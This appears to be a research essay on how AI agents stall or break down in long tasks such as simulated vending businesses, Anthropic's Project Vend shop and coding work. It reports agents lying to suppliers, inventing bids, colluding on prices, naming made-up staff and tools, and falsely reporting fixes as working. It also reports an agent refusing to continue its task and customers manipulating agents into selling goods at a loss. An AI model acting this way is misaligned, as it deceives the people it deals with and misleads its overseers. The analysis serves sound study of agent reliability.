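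The averages combine very different runs. Sonnet increased its net worth in three of its five runs, so it did not typically get into trouble around day 102. The human was still selling on day 67, when the five hours ran out. That one run shows that a newcomer can do the job with these tools, but not how often people would fail at it. The participant thought they were very unlikely to ever go bankrupt.

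### When the date comes before the goods

Most of the failures that Backlund and Petersson describe begin when the agent treats an expected delivery date as proof that the goods have arrived. It gets the date from the order's confirmation e-mail, and that morning it tells the sub-agent to fill the machine. If the delivery comes later in the day, the goods aren't in storage yet, and the sub-agent reports an error. The agent then usually looks for something to blame, such as a broken system or a dishonest supplier, rather than concluding that it acted too early.

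Waiting would have solved the problem. The agent gets another e-mail when the goods arrive, and it can check its storage with a single tool call. Tool calls also move the clock forward, so the goods might arrive while the agent is writing its first complaint.

Good evidence against the false belief was easy to get in the shop, unlike on the road outside Mt. Moon, but the models either never looked for it or looked only once.

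The simulation gave the agent a delivery date without a time and started the agent's day in the morning, which made it easy to assume that the goods had already arrived. An arrival time might have prevented many of these stalls. But a shopkeeper has to cope with late deliveries, and the models' response was far out of proportion to a delay of a few hours.

### From a late delivery to the FBI

The best-known case is the shortest of Sonnet's five runs, which covered about 18 simulated days. Sonnet had made the delivery mistake, and it also acted as if it would fail after ten days without sales, when the real condition is ten days of unpaid fees. As this false deadline approached, it searched the web for emergency contacts and wrote to an executive team that didn't exist.

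At message 245, Sonnet announced that it was closing the business. The simulation has no way to close the business, so it kept charging the daily fee. Sonnet decided that someone was taking money from a closed account, rather than that the shop was still open, and at message 359 it reported an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime" to the FBI. The report was an e-mail inside the simulation, where nothing could reply on the FBI's behalf.

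When the harness prompted Sonnet to continue, it refused, writing that the business was dead and that the case was now a matter for law enforcement. By message 430 it was citing the laws of physics. By message 471 it was describing its own silence, and the run continued for another 600 messages.

Sonnet calculated that the thieves had taken $24 and that $476 was "under attack". The lowest net worth among its five runs was also $476, so this was probably the worst of them. The missing $24 was only twelve days' fees, and Sonnet lost more in the income it could have earned if it had managed to fill its machine.

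Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage only once, before the goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It then e-mailed the supplier every day. Its first threats of legal action gave 30 days' notice, and later threats gave progressively less, down to one second.

By then Haiku was demanding $30,926.50 by e-mail for an order worth $272.50. The arithmetic in the e-mail is correct, including $154 for 77 days of fees, but $30,500 of the total is an invented charge for the destruction of the business. Haiku later told its sub-agent to prepare a "total nuclear legal intervention", when the sub-agent could have moved the goods from storage into the machine.

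In its worst run, o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, spent some time after the delivery mistake looking for someone who could resolve the problem. Then it began typing out actions, such as advancing to the next day, instead of calling the tool. It made no valid tool call in the last 1,300 or so messages of the run. The reminder to use its tools came after every attempt but didn't explain what was wrong with the format. A specific error message might have helped, though Backlund and Petersson didn't test one.

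### Gemini rereads an e-mail

An agent can recover from a very bad state, as Gemini 2.0 Flash did. At message 245, it wrote that its business had failed and that it could not continue. More than 700 messages later, it was begging for something to do and offering to search for cat videos or write a screenplay about a sentient vending machine. It then began to narrate its situation as a story in which a listless agent checks its inbox because it has nothing to lose.

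In the story, the agent rereads an e-mail and notices that it arrived after the failed attempt to fill the machine. Gemini worked out that the goods had come in the meantime, told the sub-agent to try again and made some sales.

After more than 800 messages, Gemini ended the stall by comparing two times it already had. Claude Opus 4.5 got past Erika's Gym in a similar way when it came back and saw a tree it had already walked past. Writing a story may have helped Gemini by giving it a reason to do something other than refuse. The recovery may also have been luck, since Backlund and Petersson report that the models rarely recovered.

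### Familiar patterns and a new one

| Run | What kept the stall going | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, shortest run | Treated each new fee as further proof of a crime | Persistent false belief |
| Sonnet, second-shortest run | Blamed the machine's location for poor sales and looked into permits for a new one | Persistent false belief, goal fixation |
| Haiku | Wrote to the supplier every day and didn't check its storage again | Persistent false belief, failure to change strategy |
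| o3-mini, worst run | Described the tool call it wanted to make, over and over | Loop, failure to change strategy |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Thought it was down to its last few dollars with about half its starting money left | Persistent false belief |

Four of the five Pokémon patterns therefore also occur in a text-only shop, and the most important one, the persistent false belief, takes much the same form there. Poor vision can't be the cause here, and neither can summaries that turn guesses into facts, because this harness doesn't prompt the model to write summaries.

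The fifth pattern, a wrong entry in the notes, is harder to find. Sonnet wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day, including whether the day had been good or bad, but never read it again. In the published excerpts, the false beliefs are in the models' messages rather than their notes. Haiku's e-mails may still have kept its error going as a wrong note would. Its false belief lasted more than 100 simulated days, while its context window filled after an average of 32. The failed check of the storage had probably dropped out of the window long before the end, but each new e-mail restated the accusation.

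The Pokémon playthroughs contain no close match for what Backlund and Petersson call a meltdown, in which the agent turns from its task to something irrelevant, becomes more and more extreme and rarely recovers. Claude's repeated tests of the eastern wall of Mt. Moon stayed much the same, while Haiku's demands in Vending-Bench grew every week. Gemini 2.5 Pro's "agent panic" comes closest, but its goals of healing the team and leaving the cave were still relevant to the game.

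The escalation may come from repetition. In a June 2026 interview with the founders on the podcast Latent Space, one of the hosts suggested that Sonnet kept trying to quit and seeing another charge, perhaps 30 times. Each exchange stays in the context window and influences the tone of the next. Haiku's shrinking deadlines make some sense, since someone who has already sent a final notice can only send a stronger one.

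A later experiment supports the idea that repeated failure can have this effect, at least in some models. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models tasks such as unsolvable number puzzles and rejected every answer. Over eight turns, the average frustration in the replies of Google's Gemma 3 27B rose from 1.5 to 5.5 on a ten-point scale. Google's Gemini models also produced distressed replies, but for every other model, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, less than 1% of replies were strongly negative. They traced the difference to the later stages of training and nearly eliminated the problem in Gemma by training it further on 280 pairs of replies. However, the conversations were short and did not involve running a business.

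The meltdowns, the most quoted part of *Vending-Bench*, probably didn't cause the stalls. Sonnet had already failed to fill its machine before it wrote to anyone, and o3-mini stalled for 1,300 messages in a calm tone. The meltdowns mainly made recovery less likely, because an agent that spends every day on legal threats does nothing that could reveal its mistake. Backlund and Petersson don't report how many runs melted down and how many just went quiet. Counting them would require a precise definition of a meltdown. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) bases its definition on disorder in the sequence of tool calls, which would probably miss Haiku, whose daily e-mails were extreme but regular.

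### Waiting for tomorrow

Some agents stopped running their business. Daily tool use fell over time in all the main models, most noticeably in o3-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o. In its longest run, o3-mini had periods when it only moved on to the next day, without restocking the machine or writing to suppliers. o3-mini's average net worth rose at first, then levelled off and finally fell as it paid the fee without selling anything.

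Part of this decline arises because the average covers fewer runs as the days go on, but the idle stretches also appear in individual runs.

Backlund and Petersson tested whether the fee affected the agent's behaviour by running GPT-4o mini in shops with different fees. With a fee of $5 a day, no run lasted 100 days. With no fee, the agent had more money to spend on stock and couldn't go bankrupt from waiting, but it didn't sell more. It got stuck in loops of waiting for the next day.

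Vending-Bench suggests that the agent lacked the pressure of a recurring cost. This resembles MrCheeze's view that Claude kept returning to dead ends because it never got impatient. Without a recurring cost, an idle day also looks harmless, since the balance stays the same and nothing reports the missed sales. But the test covered one small model with five runs per setting, and the results varied a lot.

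A fee doesn't reliably prevent stalls, either. In Sonnet's shortest run, the $2 charge was what turned a closed shop into a crime scene.

### Does a full window explain the stalls?

The models did not consistently stop selling when their context windows filled. The window is the most obvious possible cause of the stalls, since these runs use about 25 million tokens and the model sees only 30,000 at a time. If growing input confused the models, they should have failed while the window was filling. Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model's window filled with the day its sales stopped. Sonnet's window was full by day 51 on average, but it kept selling until day 102. o3-mini kept selling for 34 days after its window filled. Haiku stopped selling on day 8, more than three weeks before its window was full.

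Across the nine models, the correlation between the two days was only 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Backlund and Petersson conclude that growing input can't be the only explanation.

Nine averages are very little evidence, however. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, the correlation rises to about 0.81. That model's mean and worst results are identical to the cent, so its figures may come from a single run. Three other Gemini models stopped selling within a week of their windows filling. Even a high correlation wouldn't show that full windows stop sales, because the day a model's window fills and the day it stops selling both depend on how many tokens it uses per simulated day. The two could therefore rise and fall together even if a full window did no harm.

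In a second test, Backlund and Petersson ran GPT-4o mini with context windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. It did worse with more history, and its use of the memory tools hardly changed. Again, this was one small model, and later work doesn't show a consistent benefit from short windows. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) found that shortening the history made some models, mostly small or older ones, decline faster as tasks got longer.

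The two tests also point to different ways a window can cause trouble. A long input may distract the model, and a full window makes it forget, because the harness then drops a piece of old history for every new one. The timing of the last sales is evidence against distraction, because the input stopped growing weeks before Sonnet and o3-mini failed. But it is compatible with forgetting, which begins only once the window is full. The window test suggests distraction rather than forgetting, because GPT-4o mini forgot least with 60,000 tokens and still did worse.

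The logs are more informative than either test. Haiku's average figures suggest that it went wrong before anything had dropped out of its context window. Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered with the help of an email it had already read. In both cases the model had the relevant facts, or could have got them with one tool call, but drew the wrong conclusion. A larger memory would not have corrected that, though it might have helped in other runs, such as those where an agent forgot its orders.

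In the Latent Space interview, Backlund gives context length a larger role than the paper does. He recalls that almost the main lesson was that very full context windows "crashed the models, sort of", and adds that AI companies weren't yet training their models for long contexts. But the models in the test accepted between 100,000 and 2 million tokens, so a full 30,000-token window was well within their limits.

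All of these models have long been superseded. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025 and Claude 3.5 Haiku in February 2026, according to its *Model deprecations*. Andon Labs has moved on to a second version of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports that this version adds delayed deliveries and adversarial suppliers. Backlund says that models now survive the benchmark's full simulated year "all the time".

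## Newer models running shops, simulated and real

A model can survive a simulated year and still run its shop badly, or even stop running it. In November 2025, Andon Labs released Vending-Bench 2, a harder version of its vending simulation. The agent starts with $500, as before, but now has to last a full year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to the Japanese news site TechFeed. Besides dishonest suppliers and late deliveries, it faces orders that never arrive and customers who demand refunds. Unsold stock no longer counts towards the score, which Epoch AI describes as the money the agent has at the end, averaged over five runs.

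Claude Opus 5 topped the leaderboard in late July 2026 with an average of $11,181.87. That is about 18% of the roughly $63,000 a year that Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn. The $63,000 is an estimate, whereas the human figure in the first Vending-Bench was a person's actual result. The gap doesn't show whether Opus 5 sold too little every day or sold well until August and then stopped.

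### Fewer breakdowns, more deceit

Andon Labs' accounts of its 2026 runs are mostly about dishonesty. In *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 falsely tells a supplier that a competing distributor has quoted a lower price. It also plans to become a rival's wholesaler to dictate the rival's prices. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 made up supplier bids. These tactics are meant to make money, so they aren't stalls, but they make the score harder to interpret. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier models but did worse on the benchmark.

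In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run rival machines and can e-mail one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Sol won that round with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200. (TechRepublic and Vending Times link Opus 5's $11,182 to the competition, but TechFeed attributes it to the runs with a single agent.)

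None of this resembles Claude 3.5 Sonnet's report to the FBI. The scores are averages over five runs, so they don't rule out a meltdown in one of them. But Backlund says that models now routinely survive the year, so meltdowns have probably become rare in this simulation.

### A store that sells by itself

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gives a better view of what newer agents do from month to month. It gave eight models an online store to run for 365 simulated days. The catalogue contains 98,843 real products from 1688, a Chinese wholesale site owned by Alibaba, where several of the researchers work. The agent starts with 2,000 yuan in cash and a deposit of 1,000 yuan, and it can list up to 50 products at once. Every 12 simulated hours, the harness starts the agent's turn with a short status report. The agent can then use 26 tools, for instance to search the catalogue, change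 prices or look up an order, before it ends the turn.

The store keeps no stock. When a customer orders something, the simulation buys it from the supplier and ships it without any action by the agent. A refund or bad review can arrive up to a week after delivery. Either one lowers the store's rating, which can reduce demand for all of its products.

Shi and colleagues ran each model three times on each of two harnesses, for 48 runs in total. The ReAct harness offers only the 26 tools, which include a memory document. Hermes adds code execution, planning, further memory and "skills", which are procedures the agent writes for itself and can revise. Three people with no experience of online selling each ran the store for a simulated year, as did a simple program that follows fixed rules.

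| Operator | Harness | Final net assets, in yuan | Turns with a tool call in the quietest 30 days | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Dashboard | 217,610 | 100% | 8,311 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Hermes | 59,460 | 22% | 1,366 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Hermes | 52,930 | 66% | 4,831 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ReAct | 40,890 | 99% | 7,257 |
| Kimi K2.6 | ReAct | 24,990 | 11% | 1,228 |
| Simple program | None | 24,480 | 100% | 3,236 |
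| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | ReAct | 6,560 | 31% | 660 |

The best combination, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max on the Hermes harness, ended with 27.3% of the humans' average, but that was almost 20 times what it started with. Even the weakest combination more than doubled its money. Seven of the eight models earned more on Hermes than on the ReAct harness, and Qwen3.7-Max earned nearly three times as much.

Six of the 16 combinations did worse than the simple program. Each day, the program drops products that have gone a week without a sale or whose supplier has a problem, then fills the gaps using keywords from a daily market report.

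However, inactivity explains only part of the gap between the models and the humans. GPT-5.6 Sol on ReAct used a tool in nearly every turn and still ended with less than a fifth of the humans' assets. Qwen3.7-Max earned the most on Hermes despite its long quiet periods, though its three runs varied widely. The humans took almost five times as many orders as Qwen3.7-Max, at a lower profit margin. They also moved to more expensive goods as their cash grew, while GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash stayed in much the same price range all year.

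### When doing nothing is a stall

An agent that wakes up twice a day and immediately ends its turn is still taking steps, so a long run of such turns can count as a stall if there was something useful to do. Sales are a poor milestone in MerchantBench because the store makes them even when the agent does nothing. A better milestone is a change the agent makes that later earns money, such as a new listing.

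The simulation makes neglect costly but hard to notice. A new listing starts with 20% of its full exposure to customers and reaches 100% after 14 days. Its exposure then fades, falling to half after about 88 more days according to Shi and colleagues' formula. A neglected store therefore keeps selling for months with no sudden drop to alert the agent, whereas an unattended vending machine runs empty.

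| Failure | Example | Stall? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual inactivity | On ReAct, the share of turns in which Qwen3.7-Max used a tool fell from 68% to 23% over the year | Yes, if listings fade or slots stay empty; no, if a full shelf needs little work |
| Watching fewer things | The same model's checks for supplier problems rose from 14% to 34% of its tool calls, while it did little to find new products | Yes, a loop of routine checks |
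| Giving up | Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that its store couldn't recover, and did nothing in 355 of the remaining 523 turns | Yes, caused by a persistent false belief |
| Ignoring delayed feedback | DeepSeek-V4-Pro left listings unchanged after refunds | No, the store performs worse but can still progress |
| Emptying the shelf | Claude Opus 4.8 went from 47 listings to three | Yes, caused by a persistent false belief |
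| Wrong end date | Qwen3.7-Max stopped filling empty slots 83 days early | No, it corrected itself within days |

Kimi gave up even though the Hermes prompt included the instruction "Keep working until the task is actually complete". That instruction doesn't help much if the agent has concluded that nothing is left to try.

Claude Opus 4.8 emptied its shelf because it believed that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest. In the simulation, each product has its own demand, so removing one does nothing for the others, and the task prompt warned that empty slots reduce exposure. Across its three Hermes runs, the model called the memory tool 261 times and labelled its hypotheses as validated or rejected. But the remaining products would have kept selling whether or not its theory was right, and it is easy to mistake those sales for confirmation.

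Qwen3.7-Max's mistake was easier to detect because it could be checked on a specific date, while Opus 4.8's theory about customers never faced such a test. On day 282, Qwen3.7-Max misremembered day 285 as the end of the year and stopped filling empty slots. It noticed the error when the store was still open after day 285.

Newer models also have trouble learning from ordinary repetition. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had 18 models run up to four simulated online stores for a year. The models bargained with suppliers, about a quarter of whom turned fraudulent. GPT-5.6 Sol multiplied its starting money by 14, although it ranked 16th at avoiding fraud. Four models went bankrupt in some of their runs.

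Fan and colleagues examined 8,647 repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier. For 16 of the 18 models, they found no clear sign that the agent bargained the price down over the year, even though the harness gave each agent room for 20 notes, which it could have used to record past prices. This shows that agents don't automatically benefit from experience in a long run, but it isn't a stall, because the shops could keep growing. The researchers, who work mainly at Alibaba, report that Alibaba's own Qwen3.8-Max-Preview improved the most.

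### A fridge in Anthropic's office

Unlike these online stores, where the customers are formulas, Project Vend sold to Anthropic's own employees, who could talk to the shopkeeper. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model then getting lost in Mt. Moon, in charge of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payments. The agent, which they called Claudius, chose the products, set prices, kept notes and dealt with customers on Slack, an office chat service. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and played the wholesalers. Under the prompt, which Simon Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, Claudius was to "generate profits" and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

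Anthropic reports that Claudius for a time told customers to pay into a Venmo account that it had made up. Anthropic doesn't say how long this lasted or whether Claudius repeated the claim after someone objected, so it may not have been a persistent false belief. It also differs from a wrong note about a cave because other people act on it, and a customer could send money to the wrong place without Claudius noticing anything unusual.

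Another error did come back after a correction. An employee asked why Claudius offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and said it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It went back to its old behaviour after reaching the right conclusion, much as Claude kept retesting the eastern wall in Mt. Moon.

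Poor memory may be part of the explanation, since Anthropic describes learning and memory as substantial problems in this phase. Customers also kept asking for discounts, and Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree. The shop was still making sales, so this counts as a stall only if the milestone is a profit. The shop made no progress toward one, and its value fell most sharply when Claudius bought metal cubes and sold them at a loss.

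Claudius also missed easy profits. When someone offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

### The shopkeeper who became a person

On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to look for another restocking service. Overnight, it claimed to have signed its contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. In the morning, it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't do this. Claudius became alarmed and tried to send many e-mails to Anthropic's security staff.

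Claudius then noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes recorded a meeting that never took place, in which security told it that someone had modified it to believe it was a person, as a joke. Claudius gave this explanation to its puzzled colleagues and went back to work.

Claudius kept acting on a false belief despite clear objections, and it turned from its task to increasingly strange claims. This is close to a meltdown, except that Claudius recovered within about a day. At first, telling it that Sarah didn't exist only started a quarrel. A wrong entry in its notes then seems to have helped it recover, although such entries usually prolong an error. The invented meeting let Claudius drop its claim and still explain everything it had said. Gemini 2.0 Flash also recovered through a story, but its story led it to a real e-mail.

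The setup may have contributed to the episode. Claudius had been told it was using e-mail when it was on Slack, and Anthropic concedes that parts of the arrangement were somewhat deceptive. The company doesn't know what triggered the episode or why it ended.

### Procedures and a manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a loss became rare in the later phase, after the company switched Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, even though the business had expanded to New York and London. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before placing an order.

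One of the most effective changes was to make Claudius follow procedures. When a customer requested a new product, its prompt required it to research the price and delivery time before answering. A procedure like this applies every time, whether or not the model remembers the mistake that led to it. Customers had also grown tired of pressing for discounts, so the better results weren't due to the model and its tools alone.

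Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager called Seymour Cash, another instance of the same model. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite its manager. Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots, a weakness that Gemini's critic in Pokémon Blue also had.

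The two agents sometimes chatted all night. One exchange about "eternal transcendence" lasted 12 hours and 47 minutes by Cash's count, and Claudius listed 27 notes about it among its achievements. The agents kept answering each other's congratulations with grander ones. Firmer prompts eventually stopped this.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a similar but bleaker escalation. The report covers seven office machines run by six different models. Some of its episodes come from the same business as Anthropic's, which Claudius had named "Vendings and Stuff". In one deployment, customers wanted refunds that only Andon Labs' staff could pay, and the staff didn't respond for a while. The manager agent, a Claude Sonnet 4, wrote about a "nuclear payment apocalypse" and created many practically meaningless notes and tasks.

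The agent correctly believed that it couldn't pay the refunds. The arrangement with the staff blocked the payments, and the model turned the delay into a meltdown. Andon Labs observes that in extreme cases, escalating language makes a situation seem so urgent that agents stop using their tools efficiently. Gemini 2.5 Pro similarly stopped using its pathfinder when its team was weak.

### Customers who mislead and staff who rescue

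People can deliberately put a false belief or a useless goal into an agent's context. At one of Andon Labs' machines, a customer persuaded Claude Sonnet 4 to rate each customer's trust and business in every message. The agent then seemed to prioritize these scores over profit. It held a "Happy Hour" at which everything cost $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It also sold $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and let the buyer pay the $1,000 out of that credit. This was goal fixation, but a person had supplied the goal and others rewarded the agent for pursuing it.

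In Project Vend, an employee with no evidence convinced Claudius that a whole department had voted for one name for the new manager. Claudius ended up announcing that a staff member called Mihir was the company's actual chief executive, and its overseers had to take back control. At another machine, people copied the Slack profile of an Andon Labs employee and got the agent to agree to sell MacBooks for $5. This was largely due to the harness, which showed the agent only a user's name and gave it little chance of telling the two accounts apart.

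Anthropic later let reporters at the Wall Street Journal test Claudius. Futurism reports that the newspaper's machine started with $1,000 and that the agent went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

People also corrected the agents. During the Happy Hour, someone asked whether the sale was financially viable. The agent calculated that it had promised goods worth about $493,345 for $40 in revenue, asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled orders. The question worked better than the objection to Claudius's discounts, perhaps because the agent could check the losses for itself. In Andon Labs' experience, reminding an agent of its profit goal helps keep it focused.

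Models stood by other false claims when questioned directly. GPT-5 told an Andon Labs employee that it had a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts, and when he doubted this, it supplied the tool's name and inputs. Even after he threatened to shut it down, it promised only to stop using the tool. These replies don't show whether GPT-5 believed the claim or was lying. The reasoning of a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, does show that it was lying, because it wrote there that it had no actual names to give before it named the four members of an imaginary pricing team.

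### Who notices, and when

| Error | Setting | How it came to light | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing products to help the rest | MerchantBench | Researchers studied the agent's memory | Up to 268 simulated days |
| Wrong end date | MerchantBench | The date passed | A few simulated days |
| Belief that it was a person | Anthropic's office | Staff objected | About a day |
| Staff discounts | Anthropic's office | An employee questioned them | Came back within days |
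| "Eternal transcendence" | Anthropic's office | Staff found the messages in the morning | Nearly 13 hours |

Nobody intervenes in the simulations, so an error lasts until the agent happens to find evidence that it can't explain away. People in the offices often noticed errors within hours. The times aren't directly comparable, because a MerchantBench agent gets only two turns per simulated day, while two agents on Slack can exchange many messages in one night.

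The office machines were also monitored unusually closely. Andon Labs staff could still read almost every customer conversation, and the company used other models to look for misconduct. Those models were given only short stretches of messages and often couldn't verify an agent's claims. Customers could spot some errors more easily, but they had little reason to report one that saved them money.

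The real shops' results are better than the agents would have achieved without this supervision. A person had to approve each purchase on Andon Labs' machines, so nobody ordered the $5 MacBooks. Even with regular help from staff, none of those agents had made a meaningful profit by August 2025.

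## Coding agents on long software tasks

Agents are much better at writing software than at running shops. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks this skill with a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, soon after Claude 3.7 Sonnet got lost in Mt. Moon.

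A person needs about 26 hours to finish Pokémon Red, so a task at this horizon is about as long as the whole game. Agents complete half of such tasks, which they could hardly do if they regularly got stuck the way Claude Opus 4.5 did in Silph Co., so long stalls can't be the norm in this kind of work. They may still be common in the half that agents fail. The horizon also measures how long tasks take people, not agents, so a fast agent could waste many steps and still finish.

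Task length doesn't explain why Pokémon was so much harder than software tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the time horizon on software tasks at about five hours for Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6. Yet in Pokémon, Opus 4.5 spent about 112,000 steps stalled in one mansion, and Opus 4.6 never got out of Victory Road.

These horizons are rough. Cotra gives a wide 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and had often only guessed how long a person would need for them. A reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that the doubling time barely depends on such guesses, but that a systematic error in the human times could plausibly shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

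A 50% success rate is also a low standard for anyone who depends on the result. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites METR's estimates that the best public models of early 2026 had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success but only about an hour and a half at 80%. Models that can sometimes do a day's work still fail about one in five tasks that take a person 90 minutes. Checking whether those failures resemble the Pokémon stalls requires reading the logs.

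### Losing a correct fix

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, analysed the logs of 16,758 runs in which an agent tried to resolve a reported issue in a real open-source project. The issues came from SWE-bench Verified (500 issues in Python projects) and PolyBench Verified (382 issues in four programming languages). The researchers tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and five of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on three harnesses. GPT-5 made only about 31 tool calls per task on SWE-bench, so a stall here lasts for dozens of calls, whereas one in Pokémon can last for thousands of steps.

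Each task comes with a reference patch, a change to the code that is known to resolve the issue. Kim and colleagues compared this patch with the files the agent opened, the functions it looked at and the functions it edited. They assigned each failure to the first of these three stages where the agent covered less than half of what the patch changes. If the agent passed all three stages but still failed, it worked in the right place but wrote the wrong code.

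For the five stronger models, between 65% and 69% of failures on SWE-bench were of this last type with the SWE-Agent harness. On PolyBench with the same harness, GPT-5's share was only 31%, and it more often opened the right file without looking at the right function. The tools also affected where models failed. The reading stage accounted for 11% of Qwen3-Coder-480B's SWE-bench failures on SWE-Agent, but 40% on a harness that offered only a command line.

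The researchers then sorted the 914 SWE-bench failures in which an agent on SWE-Agent had edited the right functions.

| What went wrong | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least three edits to the right file, none of them in the final patch | 266 | 29.1% |
| A nearly correct edit that the agent later overwrote or damaged | 97 | 10.6% |
| The right place but the wrong logic | 302 | 33.0% |
| Edits to a wrong function in the right file | 161 | 17.6% |
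| An incomplete fix or a missed special case | 72 | 7.9% |
| No edit, although the agent had understood the problem | 16 | 1.8% |

Kim and colleagues group the runs in the top two rows as "coherence collapse", meaning the agent reached the right code and then lost its progress. These runs make up 40% of the 914 failures and 23% of all failures on this harness and benchmark.

The 266 runs with discarded edits, which the researchers call "confused thrashing", look most like a Pokémon stall. But the rule counts only edits, so an agent that tries one bad idea three times is classified the same way as one that tests three different ideas and rightly rejects each. The figure of 266 is therefore an upper limit on how many runs in this group looped or failed to change strategy.

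Coherence collapse accounted for 22% of failures in the shortest quarter of runs and 64% in the longest. An agent that keeps discarding its edits makes its own run longer, so this difference may not mean that agents get confused as their history grows. Overwriting nearly correct edits was equally common at all run lengths, so a long history probably doesn't cause it.

In five of those 97 runs, the agent wrote exactly the reference patch and later destroyed it. Claude did something similar in Mt. Moon when it deleted its notes on the route through. Kim and colleagues resubmitted the five lost patches, and all passed the benchmark's tests. The researchers suggest freezing an edit as soon as it passes the project's existing tests.

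Unsurprisingly, copies of the reference patch passed. It is harder for an agent to recognise during a run that an edit is worth freezing. A project's existing tests often don't cover the reported issue, so an edit can pass them without fixing it.

Another experiment suggests that agents do better when told they are on the right track. Whenever GPT-5 opened a file that the reference patch changes, the harness confirmed that the file was relevant. With this feedback, GPT-5 solved 4.6 percentage points more of the SWE-bench tasks, although the messages contained nothing about how to fix the code. A real user has no reference patch, so the researchers also tried confirming any file that at least three of the six other models had opened. GPT-5's success rate rose from 66% to 69%, which could be chance. Only about half of the files this method picked out were relevant.

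### One bug, four times

Kim and colleagues' categories don't show why an agent persists with a bad fix. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Memory Isn't Learning*, examines this more closely from the perspective of a developer who built a music app with Claude. Meiklejohn refers in the introduction to a bug that happened five times, but counts four in the account itself.

The app was supposed to mark a concert as live when its start time arrived. Every minute, the server looked up the scheduled concerts, but the database returned dates in a longer format than Claude's code expected. The code failed to read them, logged an error and kept running. The feature was broken for 24 hours before Meiklejohn, watching a concert from home, noticed that the app had not marked it as live. The emergency fix made the database convert its dates to plain text.

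The next day, Claude wrote a companion feature to mark concerts as finished. It copied the original faulty query into the new code and, in the same change, removed the fix from the old code. Eight minutes later, another change made both features read the database's own date format. But one of them still converted dates to text, as the emergency fix had done, and the updated code couldn't read text. Meiklejohn discovered this after no concert had gone live automatically for two days.

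Development continued between the failures, so this isn't one long stall, but the false belief that the feature worked persisted. During the first failure, the server recorded evidence against this belief every minute, but neither Claude nor Meiklejohn checked. Nobody had ticked the box in the test plan for trying the feature on the live server. The belief was based on the code looking correct, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku in Vending-Bench based its case against its supplier on a single look into its storage.

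Meiklejohn's project rules record other incidents that match the Pokémon patterns. Claude once tried the same broken fix eleven times in a row, which is a failure to change strategy. Meiklejohn responded with a rule that Claude must try something fundamentally different after two failed attempts with a similar strategy. Such a rule is less risky in software than in Pokémon, because a coding agent can return to its earlier approach immediately, whereas Opus 4.7 had to walk back when it left a cave too early.

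On another occasion, Claude reported that a fix was working, but it hadn't restarted the server, so the new code had never run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a similar error when it believed it had crossed Mt. Moon. In both cases, Claude assumed it had reached a milestone because it had taken an action that should have led to it.

The rules file grew to more than 500 lines, and Claude could also save lessons in memory files that it read at the start of each conversation. Meiklejohn estimates that this memory prevented zero mistakes. That is probably too low, since prevented mistakes are hard to notice. Some lessons were also missing rather than ignored. For example, Claude saved no note after merging a change without waiting for the automatic tests, and it later did the same thing again.

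Still, the account shows that correct notes are not enough. Stalls in the games often began with a wrong note, but Meiklejohn complains that Claude had correct rules and broke them, much as Claude 3.7 ignored its note about the eastern wall in Mt. Moon.

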